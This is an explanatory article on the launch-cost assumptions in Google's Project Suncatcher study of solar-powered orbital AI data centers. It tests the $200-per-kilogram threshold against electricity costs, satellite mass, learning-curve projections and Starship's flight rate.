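# Launch cost thresholds in Google's Project Suncatcher analysis and the role of Starship

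## What is Project Suncatcher, and why does the price of launch matter to it?

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project that aims to run artificial intelligence on satellites instead of in data centers on the ground. Each satellite would carry solar panels and tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for training and running AI models. Lasers would link a cluster of satellites so that they work like a single data center. The main attraction is the power supply, because a solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, while data centers on the ground compete for electricity and land. The drawback is that every part of the system must be launched by rocket.

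The project belongs to Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team that Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-founded. Travis Beals, a senior director on the team, leads Suncatcher and wrote its public announcement of 4 November 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Beals (2025) called the project a moonshot, Google's word for a long-shot research bet, and listed four obstacles: fast links between satellites, tight formation flying, radiation, and the cost of launch. Google can work on the first three in its own laboratories but depends on rocket companies for the fourth.

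Google's top management had already seen the idea by then. Smith (2025), in *Google's "Suncatcher" announced*, says his design firm built interactive visualizations for a pitch to executives including chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin. Smith credits the visuals with helping to win approval, though as a contractor he has an interest in saying so.

### The study behind the project

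Alongside the announcement, Google released a preprint, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. It has nine authors: Agüera y Arcas, Beals, Maria Biggs, Jessica Bloom, Thomas Fischbacher, Konstantin Gromov, Urs Köster, Rishiraj Pravahan and James Manyika. Agüera y Arcas conceived the project, and Bloom carried out the launch cost analysis. The acknowledgments also list Amaan Pirani for cost modeling and the satellite company Muon Space for a technical and economic feasibility analysis.

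The researchers revised the study in June 2026, updating the reference list but keeping the central claim about launch, that the price of reaching low Earth orbit may fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Bloom and her co-authors examined whether launch costs alone would rule out the idea, and they say they did not attempt a full study of its economics.

### How the design turns into kilograms

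Low Earth orbit (LEO) means orbits up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Suncatcher's satellites would fly at about 650 km, moving at about 7.5 km per second and circling the planet in just under 98 minutes. On many orbits at that height, a satellite would spend around a third of each lap in Earth's shadow and need batteries to keep working. The proposed orbit is therefore a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous one, which follows the line between day and night. Earth's slight bulge at the equator turns the plane of this orbit by about one degree a day, which matches the planet's motion around the Sun and keeps the panels lit nearly all the time. This also makes the satellites lighter, since they can do without heavy batteries.

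In that orbit, according to Beals, a panel can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, or nearly 12,000 kilowatt-hours per square meter over a year of unbroken light. A square meter of ground at middle latitudes receives about an eighth of that, roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, because of night, cloud and a low sun. The advantage over a panel in a sunny desert is smaller.

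The study's worked example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, with near neighbors about 100 to 200 meters apart. No current formation flies that tightly. The satellites need to be close because their laser links must carry tens of terabits per second to match a data center's internal network. At long range, the light that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so conventional links between satellites thousands of kilometers apart are far too slow. Flying close together provides a strong enough signal without bigger telescopes or stronger lasers, which would add weight. Google's team has sent 800 gigabits per second each way between a single pair of transceivers in the lab. Its orbital models also suggest that modest thruster firings would hold the formation together, limiting the propellant each satellite must carry.

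The remaining hardware is essential to any satellite of this kind. A data center on the ground gets power through a cable, sheds heat with water or fans, and has technicians to replace dead chips. A satellite has to carry hardware for each of these jobs, which adds to its mass.

For other satellites, the study assumes solar cells that convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of the panel. A square meter of panel would then yield about 0.27 kilowatts, so a gigawatt, the scale Beals mentions for the long run, would take about 3.7 square kilometers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that Jeff Thornburg, who runs the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems, has warned that arrays of the size orbital data centers need would be expensive to launch.

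Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can shed that heat only by radiating it. A surface at 27°C can radiate at most about 460 watts per square meter from each face, so a kilowatt of computing needs more than two square meters of radiating surface, plus pipes to carry the heat to it. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but then the chips have to run hotter too. Beals said in NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) that the radiators are among the heaviest components of the first satellite, and that the team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips.

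The chips also require less obvious mass in the form of radiation shielding and spares. Google tested its Trillium TPU in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities after a dose of 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad that the researchers expect a shielded chip to absorb over a five-year mission. A more sensitive chip would need thicker shielding, which would add to the launch cost. Breakdowns are harder to design around because nobody is there to replace a failed TPU, and the simplest remedy in the study is to launch spares. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that such maintenance problems could be ten or even a hundred times as costly and complex in orbit.

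The cost of launching a satellite is its mass multiplied by the price per kilogram. At $3,600 per kilogram, the figure the study uses for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, a one-tonne satellite costs $3.6 million to launch. At $200 per kilogram, the level at which the researchers think launch might stop being prohibitive, it costs $200,000. Halving the satellite's mass would save as much as halving the price per kilogram, so lighter radiators would also reduce launch costs. These costs recur because the study assumes that each satellite will need replacing after about five years.

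### Price, cost and reuse

The *launch price* is what a customer pays to put a kilogram into orbit. The *launch cost* is what the launch company spends to do it. Most of the difference is the company's margin, and customers benefit from a lower cost only if the company lowers its price, perhaps because of competition or to fill more rockets.

Google has no rocket, so it must pay the price a launch provider charges. SpaceX can launch its own AI satellites at cost, and according to NPR it expects to begin deploying them as early as 2028. The same rocket could therefore make orbital computing affordable for SpaceX some time before it does so for a customer such as Google.

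News coverage often uses "launch cost" for either the price customers pay or the amount the launch company spends. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX has cut its launch costs by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. The study's $3,600 is a price, so if ARK means what SpaceX spends, the two figures can both be right without a steep recent drop.

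Quoted prices per kilogram also tend to understate what customers pay, because they are usually calculated by dividing the price of a whole launch by the most the rocket can lift to an easy orbit. A customer who uses half that capacity pays twice as much per kilogram, and bulky cargo such as folded panels can run out of room before it reaches the weight limit. The same rocket also carries less to a sun-synchronous orbit, because that orbit passes close to the poles and Earth's eastward spin doesn't help the rocket reach it.

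Reuse works on the cost side. Propellant makes up most of a rocket's weight at liftoff but only a small part of the expense. The expensive part is the machine, and for most of the history of spaceflight launch companies threw it away after one flight. If *B* is the cost of building the rocket, *n* its reuse count (the number of flights over which the company spreads that cost), *E* the expense of each flight, including propellant and refurbishment, and *m* the payload in kilograms, then:

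launch cost per kilogram = (*B* / *n* + *E*) / *m*

To illustrate the effect of reuse with invented numbers, suppose a rocket costs $50 million to build and $5 million to fly, and carries 20,000 kg. If it flies once, the launch costs $2,750 per kilogram. Over ten flights the average falls to $500, and over a hundred to $275. Most of the savings come in the first ten flights. After that, the cost of each flight dominates, and further savings have to come from cheaper refurbishment or a larger payload. Reuse also reduces the payload a little, because the rocket must keep some propellant for landing.

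SpaceX already reuses the booster of its Falcon 9 rocket, the large first stage that does the early part of the climb. One booster made its 35th flight on 2 September 2026, two short of the record, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Completes 35th Flight in Starlink Launch* (2026). But SpaceX does not recover the smaller upper stage, so it must pay to build a new one for every mission. It is developing Starship, a much larger rocket, to recover both stages, which is why Starship is so prominent in projections of cheap launch.

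### The first satellite

Google's first Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026 aboard a Falcon 9, not a Starship. It flew on Transporter-18, one of SpaceX's rideshare missions, on which many customers share a rocket, according to Google's notice, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) identifies the rocket as a Falcon 9 and puts liftoff at 11:32 a.m. Pacific time from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The rocket carried 130 payloads, according to *SpaceX's rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space's first Otter* (Boyle, 2026). The booster was on its 25th flight and landed back at the base, according to SpaceX's mission summary as reposted in *Start von SpaceX Falcon9 mit Transporter-18 Mission* (2026).

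The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Google built it with Planet, a company that operates Earth-imaging satellites. In *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, Rojas (2026) describes how the team shook the satellite along all three axes before the flight to simulate launch, when a spacecraft can experience ten times the force of gravity and individual components 50 to 100 times. The team also ran the TPUs in a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperature swings of space. Nine days after launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Google said the satellite was operating as expected. Google hopes to keep it working for a year.

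The satellite's chips answer simple queries with a version of Gemma, Google's family of openly available AI models. They run for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite cannot shed heat fast enough for longer runs. Beals described it to NPR as "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all. A commercial data center in orbit would have to compute around the clock, so it would need either more radiator per chip, which adds launch mass, or radiators that shed more heat per kilogram. Beals also told NPR that he does not expect computing in space to become cheaper than computing on Earth within five years.

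The laser links have not flown yet. In November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 and test both the chips and the links on that mission. It has since decided to test the chips first, on a single satellite. Two more satellites, also built by Planet, are to follow in 2027 to test the laser connection, according to The News International's *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (2026). One refrigerator-sized satellite can share a Falcon 9, but clusters of dozens of satellites, each carrying dozens of TPUs, would need whole rockets. Google's talks about launches became public in May 2026, months before the first prototype launched.

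## Why $200 per kilogram?

In their design study, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judge what Google can afford to pay for launch by comparing it with the cost of electricity. An operator on the ground buys power for every hour that its computers run, while an operator in orbit gets sunlight for free but must pay to launch the solar panels and everything attached to them. If a year's share of the launch cost is about equal to a year's electricity bill, launch cost alone no longer rules out computing in orbit.

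### Launched power price

The researchers' measure is the *launched power price*, in dollars per kilowatt per year ($/kW/y):

launched power price = (satellite mass / solar power) × launch price / lifespan

The term in brackets is the mass-to-power ratio, the kilograms launched for each kilowatt the panels generate. Multiplying it by the launch price gives the cost of putting one kilowatt into orbit, and dividing by the satellite's lifespan spreads that cost evenly over its working years.

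Google has no production satellite to put into the formula, so the researchers used the Starlink v2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. They picked it as the best available stand-in because Starlink is the largest constellation in orbit. The lighter, optimized version weighs 575 kg, and they give it a life of five years. SpaceX doesn't publish its power output, which they had to estimate from the size of its panels. Studies of the satellite's brightness in the sky, among other evidence, suggest a panel area of about 105 square meters. Multiplying that area by the strength of sunlight in orbit, and by the study's figures for panel coverage and cell efficiency, gives the output:

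105 × 1.361 × 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 28 kW

That makes 20.5 kg per kilowatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, their price for a Falcon 9 launch, putting one kilowatt into orbit costs about $74,000, or roughly $14,700 a year over the five years. At $200 per kilogram, it costs about $4,100, or $810 a year.

The $3,600 is a reasonable starting point. The University of Cambridge's *space cargo costs set to plummet* gives an average of $3,868 per kilogram to low Earth orbit in 2025, based on data from more than 4,400 launches. The resulting $14,700 is the cost to a customer who buys Falcon 9 launches for satellites like these, not SpaceX's own cost.

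The researchers ran the same calculation for three other satellites. The mass-to-power ratios in the table follow from their masses and power outputs.

| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Solar power (kW) | Lifespan (years) | Mass-to-power ratio (kg/kW) | Launched power price at $3,600/kg | Launched power price at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 | 28 (estimate) | 5 | 20.5 | $14,700 | $810 |
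| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 (estimate) | 5 | 37 | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 5 | 188 | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 12.5 | 430 | $124,600 | $6,900 |

At $200 per kilogram, the results range from $810 to $7,500 depending on the satellite, a ninefold spread. Nearly all of it comes from how much power each satellite needs. OneWeb and Iridium also carry communications but use only a kilowatt or two, so their structure, antennas and electronics weigh a lot per kilowatt generated. Iridium has more than twice OneWeb's mass per kilowatt but is still slightly cheaper per year because it is built to last 12.5 years instead of five. An engineer designing a data center satellite would try much harder to keep mass per kilowatt down, so the $7,500 figure is weak evidence that such a satellite would be so expensive.

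### The electricity bill on the ground

A kilowatt of computers running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. The building around them uses more, mainly for cooling, and power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to what its computers use, accounts for the extra:

annual power bill = 8,760 × electricity price × PUE

At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.09, electricity costs about $570 per kilowatt per year. At $0.25 per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.4, it costs about $3,070, which the researchers round to $3,000.

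The PUE values are well supported by Google's reporting and a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey of American data centers. The electricity prices have a weaker source, a blog post by Nlyte Software, which sells data center management software. Yet the prices matter far more, because they vary by a factor of more than four across the range, while PUE varies by a factor of less than 1.3. A company as large as Google can choose where to build and is unlikely to choose a site with power at 25 cents, so the lower part of the range is probably the fairer test.

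Today's $14,700 is nearly five times the cost of the most expensive ground power in the comparison. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would reduce that figure to $810, near the low end of the range for ground power. A launch price of $300 per kilogram, the researchers' fallback if launch traffic grows more slowly than they project, would reduce it to about $1,200, which is also within the range.

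### One point in a band

The formula also works backwards. Instead of assuming a launch price, one can start from the power bill and ask what launch price would match it:

break-even launch price = annual power bill × lifespan / mass-to-power ratio

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not publish break-even launch prices, so the ones here are new calculations from their inputs. For the Starlink v2 mini, which has a mass of 20.5 kg per kilowatt and a five-year life, the break-even price is about $140 per kilogram if power on the ground costs $570 per kilowatt per year, and about $730 if it costs $3,000. The range falls to roughly $80 to $400 for the older Starlink v1 and $15 to $80 for OneWeb.

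Within the v2 mini's band, $200 per kilogram is the break-even launch price for an operator paying about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in a very efficient building, or 6.6 cents in an average one. In the efficient building, the break-even price is $140 at 6 cents and $230 at 10 cents. The researchers took $200 from elsewhere and used the electricity comparison only to check that it gave a result of the right size. That is sensible, but it means a launch price of $180 or $220 would have the same significance.

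### Where the number came from

The researchers give two reasons for choosing $200. One is an analogy with space-based solar power, a proposal to collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. They cite two economic analyses that put its threshold of viability at $500 per kilogram to geostationary transfer orbit, an elongated orbit that satellites use on their way to much higher altitudes. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket can carry about 40% as much to that orbit as to low Earth orbit. A launch therefore costs about two and a half times as much per kilogram to the transfer orbit, which makes $500 per kilogram there equivalent to $200 to low Earth orbit.

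The conversion is sound, but the analogy between an orbital power station and a Suncatcher satellite is looser. A power station loses energy sending power to the ground and must sell the rest in competition with ordinary electricity. A Suncatcher satellite would use its power on board and sell computing, which is worth far more per kilowatt-hour, so its owner could perhaps afford a higher launch price. The satellite would also have to carry the computers and get rid of their heat.

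The study's other reason for using $200 per kilogram is that SpaceX and others often cite it as the level below which launch could stop being the limiting cost of ambitious projects. The study lists three sources for this: a paper from a small-satellite conference, a 2011 journal article by Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, and a 2024 article about Starship. Neither Coopersmith's article nor the Starship article matches this claim very well.

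Coopersmith's $200 figure is for ground-based launch, not for SpaceX or any other rocket. In ground-based launch, the engine and most of the fuel stay on the ground. The ideas for doing this are untested, and include space elevators and capsules driven upward by lasers or microwaves. In a SpaceNews op-ed written around the end of the Space Shuttle program, he argued that rockets could not radically reduce the cost of reaching orbit, and that ground-based systems might do it for as little as $200 per kilogram. He developed the case in a longer essay, *Affordable Access to Space*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2012), where the $200 comes from cutting existing costs by up to two orders of magnitude.

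He does use the figure as something like a threshold. His example is a 3,000-tonne solar power station, which would cost $60 billion to launch at the shuttle's $20,000 per kilogram. At $2,000 it would cost $6 billion, which he calls "still a showstopper", and at $200 it would cost $600 million, which he considers large but feasible. The steps are powers of ten, so the example doesn't show whether the threshold is $200 or, say, $500. It also doesn't account for the station's high orbit, a complication the Suncatcher researchers handle properly. If $200 is the price to low Earth orbit, their conversion gives $500 per kilogram for the first leg of the trip, which raises the bill to $1.5 billion.

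*The Starship revolution in space* (2024), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, forecasts that a Starship launch might cost $100 to $200 per kilogram. The forecast is based on a cost of $10 million or less per flight, which SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk hopes will eventually fall to $2 million to $3 million. The article does not identify $200 per kilogram as the price at which anything becomes viable. Its range also describes the cost of a launch, not the price Google would pay for one.

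The Project Suncatcher analysis uses $200 per kilogram both as a prediction of launch cost and as a judgment about what a customer can afford. These are different things, and it would be a coincidence if they were the same number. The solar power analogy gives some independent support for $200 as a threshold, and the electricity comparison gives more, if that comparison holds up.

### Testing the comparison

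The researchers acknowledge that a strict like-for-like comparison would need better satellite cost figures. Some of the problems can still be quantified with their formula, though, and most of these raise the launched power price.

The Suncatcher estimate of 28 kilowatts for the Starlink v2 mini is the output of new panels in full sunlight, with no deduction for wiring, heat or power conversion. It implies about 270 watts per square meter of panel. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives about 196 watts per square meter for the much larger Starlink V3 after such losses. If the v2 mini did no better than the V3, its 105 square meters of panel would supply about 21 kilowatts, and launch at $200 per kilogram would cost about $1,100 per kilowatt per year instead of $810.

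Solar panels also lose output as they age. Forethought assumes that the cheap silicon cells on Starlink satellites lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Slava Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for a more optimistic range, with panels keeping 75% to 95% of their original output. On these assumptions, a satellite has to launch with 5% to 50% more panel than it needs at first in order to have full power on its last day.

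The launched power price also counts every kilowatt generated as if it reached the computers, but a satellite uses some of that power for pumps, thrusters, pointing controls and communications. The power bill on the ground already includes overhead, through PUE. Turyshev therefore defines a version of PUE for orbital data centers, total spacecraft power divided by the power that reaches the computers. If that ratio fell in the same range as on the ground, 1.09 to 1.4, the $810 would become $880 to $1,130.

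#### The wrong kind of satellite

A more serious problem is that the Starlink v2 mini is a communications satellite. It sends out much of its power as radio signals, while a computing satellite's processors turn nearly every watt into heat. Turyshev works out the mass of a computing satellite from its parts. For a satellite that delivers a megawatt to its computers, the panels, batteries and radiators alone come to 29.4 kg per kilowatt, and the rest of the spacecraft raises the total to between 34 and 59 kg. That is about 1.7 to 2.9 times the v2 mini's mass per kilowatt. With those masses, the Suncatcher formula gives $1,360 to $2,360 per kilowatt per year at $200 per kilogram.

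*The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an independent cost model for a 100-megawatt orbital facility, gives a similar but wider range. Its three designs weigh 21, 41 and 78 kg per kilowatt of computing, and launching them at $200 per kilogram would cost about $850, $1,660 and $3,100 per kilowatt per year. Cooling is the heaviest item in the middle design. It weighs 8 kg per kilowatt before a margin for unknowns, twice as much as the solar arrays and power distribution. All of these masses are engineering guesses, since nobody has built such a facility.

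The lightest design almost matches the Starlink v2 mini, so the Suncatcher ratio isn't impossible. But it relies on radiators running at 127°C, very light panels, little shielding and few spares. No radiator system has yet combined the temperature, weight and reliability it needs. It would be safer to treat 20.5 kg per kilowatt as a design target. At 41 kg per kilowatt, the break-even band falls from $140–730 to about $70–360.

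#### Money and time

The formula divides the launch bill by five, as though the money were free. A satellite's owner has to pay for the launch before the computers earn anything, and has to borrow that money or take it from some other use. The standard way to include this is a capital recovery factor, the fixed fraction of a loan that a borrower repays each year, interest included. For interest rate *r* and lifespan *T*:

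capital recovery factor = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*))

The researchers in effect use a factor of 0.20, which assumes five years and no interest. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, the factor is 0.264, and the $4,100 needed to launch a kilowatt at $200 per kilogram costs nearly $1,100 a year. The correction is larger for longer-lived satellites because the owner waits longer for the money. Over Iridium's 12.5 years, a 10% rate raises the annual cost by about 80%.

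The electricity price needs no such adjustment. Power companies borrow to build their plants too, and they recover the interest from their customers.

Dividing by five also assumes that every satellite works for all five years. Turyshev multiplies the annual cost by a lifetime penalty, λ*T* / (1 − e^(−λ*T*)), where λ is the yearly rate at which satellites fail for good. Over five years, an annual failure rate of 10% raises the cost of the computing actually delivered by 27%, and a rate of 20% raises it by 58%. Chips also fall behind newer ones. If satellites fail at 10% a year and the best hardware on the ground improves by 20% a year, the penalty nearly doubles the cost. An operator on the ground can put new chips into the same building, but the cost of launching an old satellite can't be recovered. Idle computers on the ground also use less electricity, while a satellite's launch cost stays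 the same however little work it does.

These corrections multiply. At 40 kg per kilowatt, which Turyshev uses as a worked example, with 10% interest and a 10% failure rate, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost about $2,700 per kilowatt per year, near the top of the terrestrial range. Under the same assumptions, the break-even launch price is roughly $40 to $220 per kilogram, depending on the price of electricity on the ground, so $200 would be low enough only where that electricity costs more than about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The interest and failure rates are illustrative, and a lower interest rate or a more reliable satellite would help, but the satellite's mass makes the largest difference.

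#### What each bill leaves out

The price of electricity includes the cost of the power plant, its fuel and the grid, but the launch price covers only transport and leaves out the solar panels. This difference is fairly small if the panels are cheap. Forethought estimates that a satellite needs about $1,200 of solar hardware, weighing 17.6 kg, to supply one kilowatt continuously for five years, which adds $240 to the annual cost. Traditional space-grade cells would add far more because they cost roughly $50 to $100 per watt, compared with less than a dollar for commercial cells.

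Including the panels allows a comparison between building a new power supply in space and building one on the ground. A new off-grid plant on the ground, with solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine, costs about $5,590 per continuous kilowatt in Forethought's more favorable case. Subtracting the $1,200 of space hardware and dividing by 17.6 kg gives a break-even launch price of about $250 per kilogram, close to $200. The same calculation gives nearly $1,100 for a plant that uses only solar power and batteries, which costs $20,307 per continuous kilowatt. The break-even price is only about $50 when the comparison is with the cheapest power available on the ground.

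The $250 figure is somewhat doubtful. It spreads the whole cost of the ground plant over five years, although a solar farm lasts much longer and Forethought spreads the cost of ground facilities over 20 years elsewhere in the same analysis. Assuming a longer life for the ground plant would put the break-even price well below $250. The calculation also counts only the weight of the solar array, while the Suncatcher formula at least counts the entire satellite.

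That last difference points to an omission that works against Google's case. The launch cost covers the satellite's structure and cooling as well as its panels, but the ground cost covers only electricity, not the building, cooling plant or grid connection. Turyshev puts the cost of such infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding computers. Spread over 20 years, that is $500 to $2,000 per kilowatt each year, often as much as the electricity. Google's researchers exclude it because they want to compare power with power. They also exclude the cost of building the satellite, for which *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8,000 per kilowatt without the computers, or $1,600 a year over a five-year life. The two omissions are therefore roughly similar in size.

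## How does the study project a price of $200 by the mid-2030s?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project a price of $200 per kilogram by extending the trend in SpaceX's prices, which fell steeply between Falcon 1, its first small rocket, and Falcon Heavy, the largest it flew before Starship. They calculate how much more cargo SpaceX would have to launch for the price to reach $200 at the same rate of decline, then consider whether it could launch that much by about 2035. They also estimate the cost of a Starship flight from its parts, a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

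### How a learning curve works

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an airplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Workers get faster with practice, managers find cheaper methods, and larger orders justify better tools. Economists have since found the same pattern, now called Wright's law, in many other industries. The percentage, called the learning rate, varies by industry.

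For launch, the researchers count output as mass put into orbit:

price = starting price × (1 − learning rate)^*d*

Here *d* is the number of times cumulative mass has doubled since the start:

*d* = log₂(cumulative mass / starting cumulative mass)

Cumulative mass is the total mass launched to date. Suppose a company has launched 100 tonnes, charges $1,000 per kilogram and has a learning rate of 20%. Its price falls to $800 at 200 tonnes, $640 at 400 tonnes and $512 at 800 tonnes. The first price cut took 100 tonnes of new cargo and the third took 400. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last unless the company launches more every year.

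Engineers often write the same law as a power function. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies it to a kind of power plant that nobody has yet built commercially, gives it as *Y* = *aX*^*b*. *Y* is the average unit cost, *a* is the cost of the first unit, *X* is cumulative output and *b* is a negative number. The learning rate is then 1 − 2^*b*, so a 20% rate means that *b* is about −0.32. Turned around, the formula gives the mass needed to reach a chosen price:

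required cumulative mass = starting mass × (starting price / target price)^(−1/*b*)

At a 20% learning rate the exponent is about 3.1, so halving the price takes 8.6 times as much cumulative mass. Small changes in the starting or target price can therefore greatly change the required mass.

### From $1,800 to $200

SpaceX's price for a Falcon 1 launch was at least $30,000 per kilogram, adjusted for inflation. When Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, the company's price had fallen to about $1,800 per kilogram. By then, SpaceX had made fewer than 100 successful launches and put about 400 tonnes into orbit. The researchers derive a learning rate of about 20% from this history and start their projection at Falcon Heavy's introduction.

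Reaching $200 means dividing the price by nine, which takes about 9.85 doublings if the price falls 20% with each one. Doubling 400 tonnes that many times gives roughly 370,000 tonnes.

| Doublings since Falcon Heavy's introduction | Cumulative mass (t) | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $1,800 |
| 2 | 1,600 | $1,152 |
| 4 | 6,400 | $737 |
| 6 | 25,600 | $472 |
| 8 | 102,400 | $302 |
| 9 | 204,800 | $242 |
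| 9.85 | about 370,000 | $200 |

The study assumes that a Starship carries 200 tonnes. Launching 370,000 tonnes would therefore take about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for a decade. The study calls this rate ambitious and expects fewer flights at first and more later, but notes that SpaceX's targets are far higher.

The study's fallback price of $300 requires about eight doublings, or 104,000 tonnes, which would take about 520 flights, or 52 a year. Nearly three-quarters of the mass in the main projection is therefore needed to lower the price from $300 to $200.

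Rockets worldwide launched about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, and SpaceX accounts for roughly 80% of the yearly total. That puts SpaceX at about 3,900 tonnes a year, while the study's projection requires an average of 37,000. The university's economists expect worldwide capacity to reach 9,100 tonnes a year by 2030 and think it could reach 32,000 by 2040, which is still less than the average SpaceX alone would need before 2035.

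Those forecasts may be too cautious. The central one assumes that payload grows by about 13% a year, the average since 2010, but it has grown by 31% a year since 2020. If SpaceX grew at 31% a year from its 2025 level, it would launch about 230,000 tonnes by the end of 2035, and the price would be about $230 on the study's curve. Reaching the full 370,000 tonnes would take growth of about 39% a year, with about 540 Starship flights in 2035 alone. That growth is somewhat faster than the rate since 2020 and would have to last twice as long.

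### How much the assumptions matter

The learning rate depends on the source of the price data and on whether the history starts with Falcon 1, the first Falcon 9 or the reusable Falcon 9. The researchers tried various choices and got rates of about 18% to 24%. They warn that the required mass is also highly sensitive to the starting point, but they do not publish a range of masses. In the table below, the first two rows use their masses, and the rest are new calculations using their formula. Each row changes only one assumption.

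| Case | Mass to launch (t) | Starship flights | Flights a year over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's main case | 370,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Target of $300 | 104,000 | 520 | 52 |
| Learning rate of 18% | 860,000 | 4,300 | 430 |
| Learning rate of 24% | 103,000 | 510 | 51 |
| Starting price of $1,400 | 170,000 | 840 | 84 |
| Starting price of $2,350 | 840,000 | 4,200 | 420 |
| Starting price of $3,600 | 3.2 million | 16,000 | 1,600 |
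| Payload of 100 t per flight | 370,000 | 3,700 | 370 |

The required mass varies more than eightfold across the study's range of learning rates. SpaceX would need about one Starship flight a week at the favorable end of the range and more than one a day at the other. A learning rate of 15%, a common rule of thumb for aerospace manufacturing, would raise the mass to about 4.7 million tonnes.

The starting price matters just as much, and $1,800 per kilogram is probably low. In 2018 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk had priced a Falcon Heavy launch at $90 million if SpaceX recovered all three boosters and $150 million if it discarded them. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues (2026), of the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, divide both prices by a payload of 64 tonnes to get $1,400 and $2,350 per kilogram. American consumer prices rose by just over a quarter between 2018 and 2025, which would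 turn $1,400 into about $1,800, so the Suncatcher figure may well come from the same division. But Falcon Heavy can lift 64 tonnes only when it discards its boosters. A flight that recovers them carries less, so its price per kilogram is higher than this division suggests.

Starting from $3,600, the study's own figure for Falcon 9, has a much larger effect. The starting price doubles, and the required mass rises to 3.2 million tonnes, or about 1,600 Starship flights a year. Even this estimate is too low, because it combines a recent price with the 400 tonnes that SpaceX had launched by 2018. SpaceX launched nearly ten times that much in 2025 alone. Starting the curve at $3,600 and 3,900 tonnes would raise the required mass to about 31 million tonnes, which no launch company could plausibly reach by 2035.

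The researchers start from Falcon Heavy's price at its introduction. They argue that a new rocket's first price probably reflects some underlying economic reality, while later prices depend more on market forces, such as whether competitors appear. This is a fair reason to use the first price when estimating how cheap launch could become, but that price is less useful to Google, which has to pay what SpaceX actually charges.

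Starship's payload affects the number of flights needed but not the total mass that SpaceX must launch. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes instead of 200, SpaceX would have to fly just over once a day on average. At the 150 tonnes that Jones and colleagues list for a fully reusable Starship, SpaceX would need about 250 flights a year.

### Why the projection needs Starship

SpaceX could in principle launch the 370,000 tonnes on its Falcon rockets, but they would have to fly far more often than they do now. Falcon 9 can carry at most about 17.5 tonnes when SpaceX recovers its booster, so it would need about 21,000 flights, or 2,100 a year. SpaceX launched it just over 165 times in 2025. Falcon Heavy would need nearly 600 flights a year even with a full 64 tonnes per flight, and it had flown only 12 times by June 2026.

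The researchers doubt that the Falcon rockets could reach the target, citing their limited payload volume. Falcon Heavy uses the same fairing, the shell that encloses the cargo, as Falcon 9. It is about 5 meters wide and holds up to 200 cubic meters. Falcon Heavy can lift heavier satellites than Falcon 9, but the shared fairing means it can't carry larger ones or many more of them. Jones and colleagues suggest this is one reason it has flown so little.

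By a rough calculation, a customer would have to pack at least 320 kg into every cubic meter of the fairing to use all 64 tonnes. Satellites with folded solar panels, at an illustrative 100 kg per cubic meter, would fill it at 20 tonnes. A $90 million Falcon Heavy launch would then cost $4,500 per kilogram, far above the $1,800 figure and more than the study's price for Falcon 9.

Starship has about 1,000 cubic meters of cargo space and is 9 meters wide. Jones and colleagues say that only rockets of this class can efficiently carry SpaceX's next Starlink satellites, which weigh up to 2,000 kg and are 7 to 8 meters across when folded. But volume can limit Starship's payload too. At 100 kg per cubic meter, it would be full at 100 tonnes, so carrying 200 tonnes would require cargo twice as dense. Google's engineers would have to design satellites that fold very flat, however much the rocket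 could lift.

### Who would buy the launches?

SpaceX will fly 1,800 Starships only if there is enough cargo for them. The researchers concede that launched mass is unlikely to keep growing so fast without large commercial constellations from companies other than SpaceX. They suggest computing in space as one possible source of that demand. The argument is therefore partly circular, because orbital data centers depend on low launch prices, which in turn depend on demand from customers such as orbital data centers.

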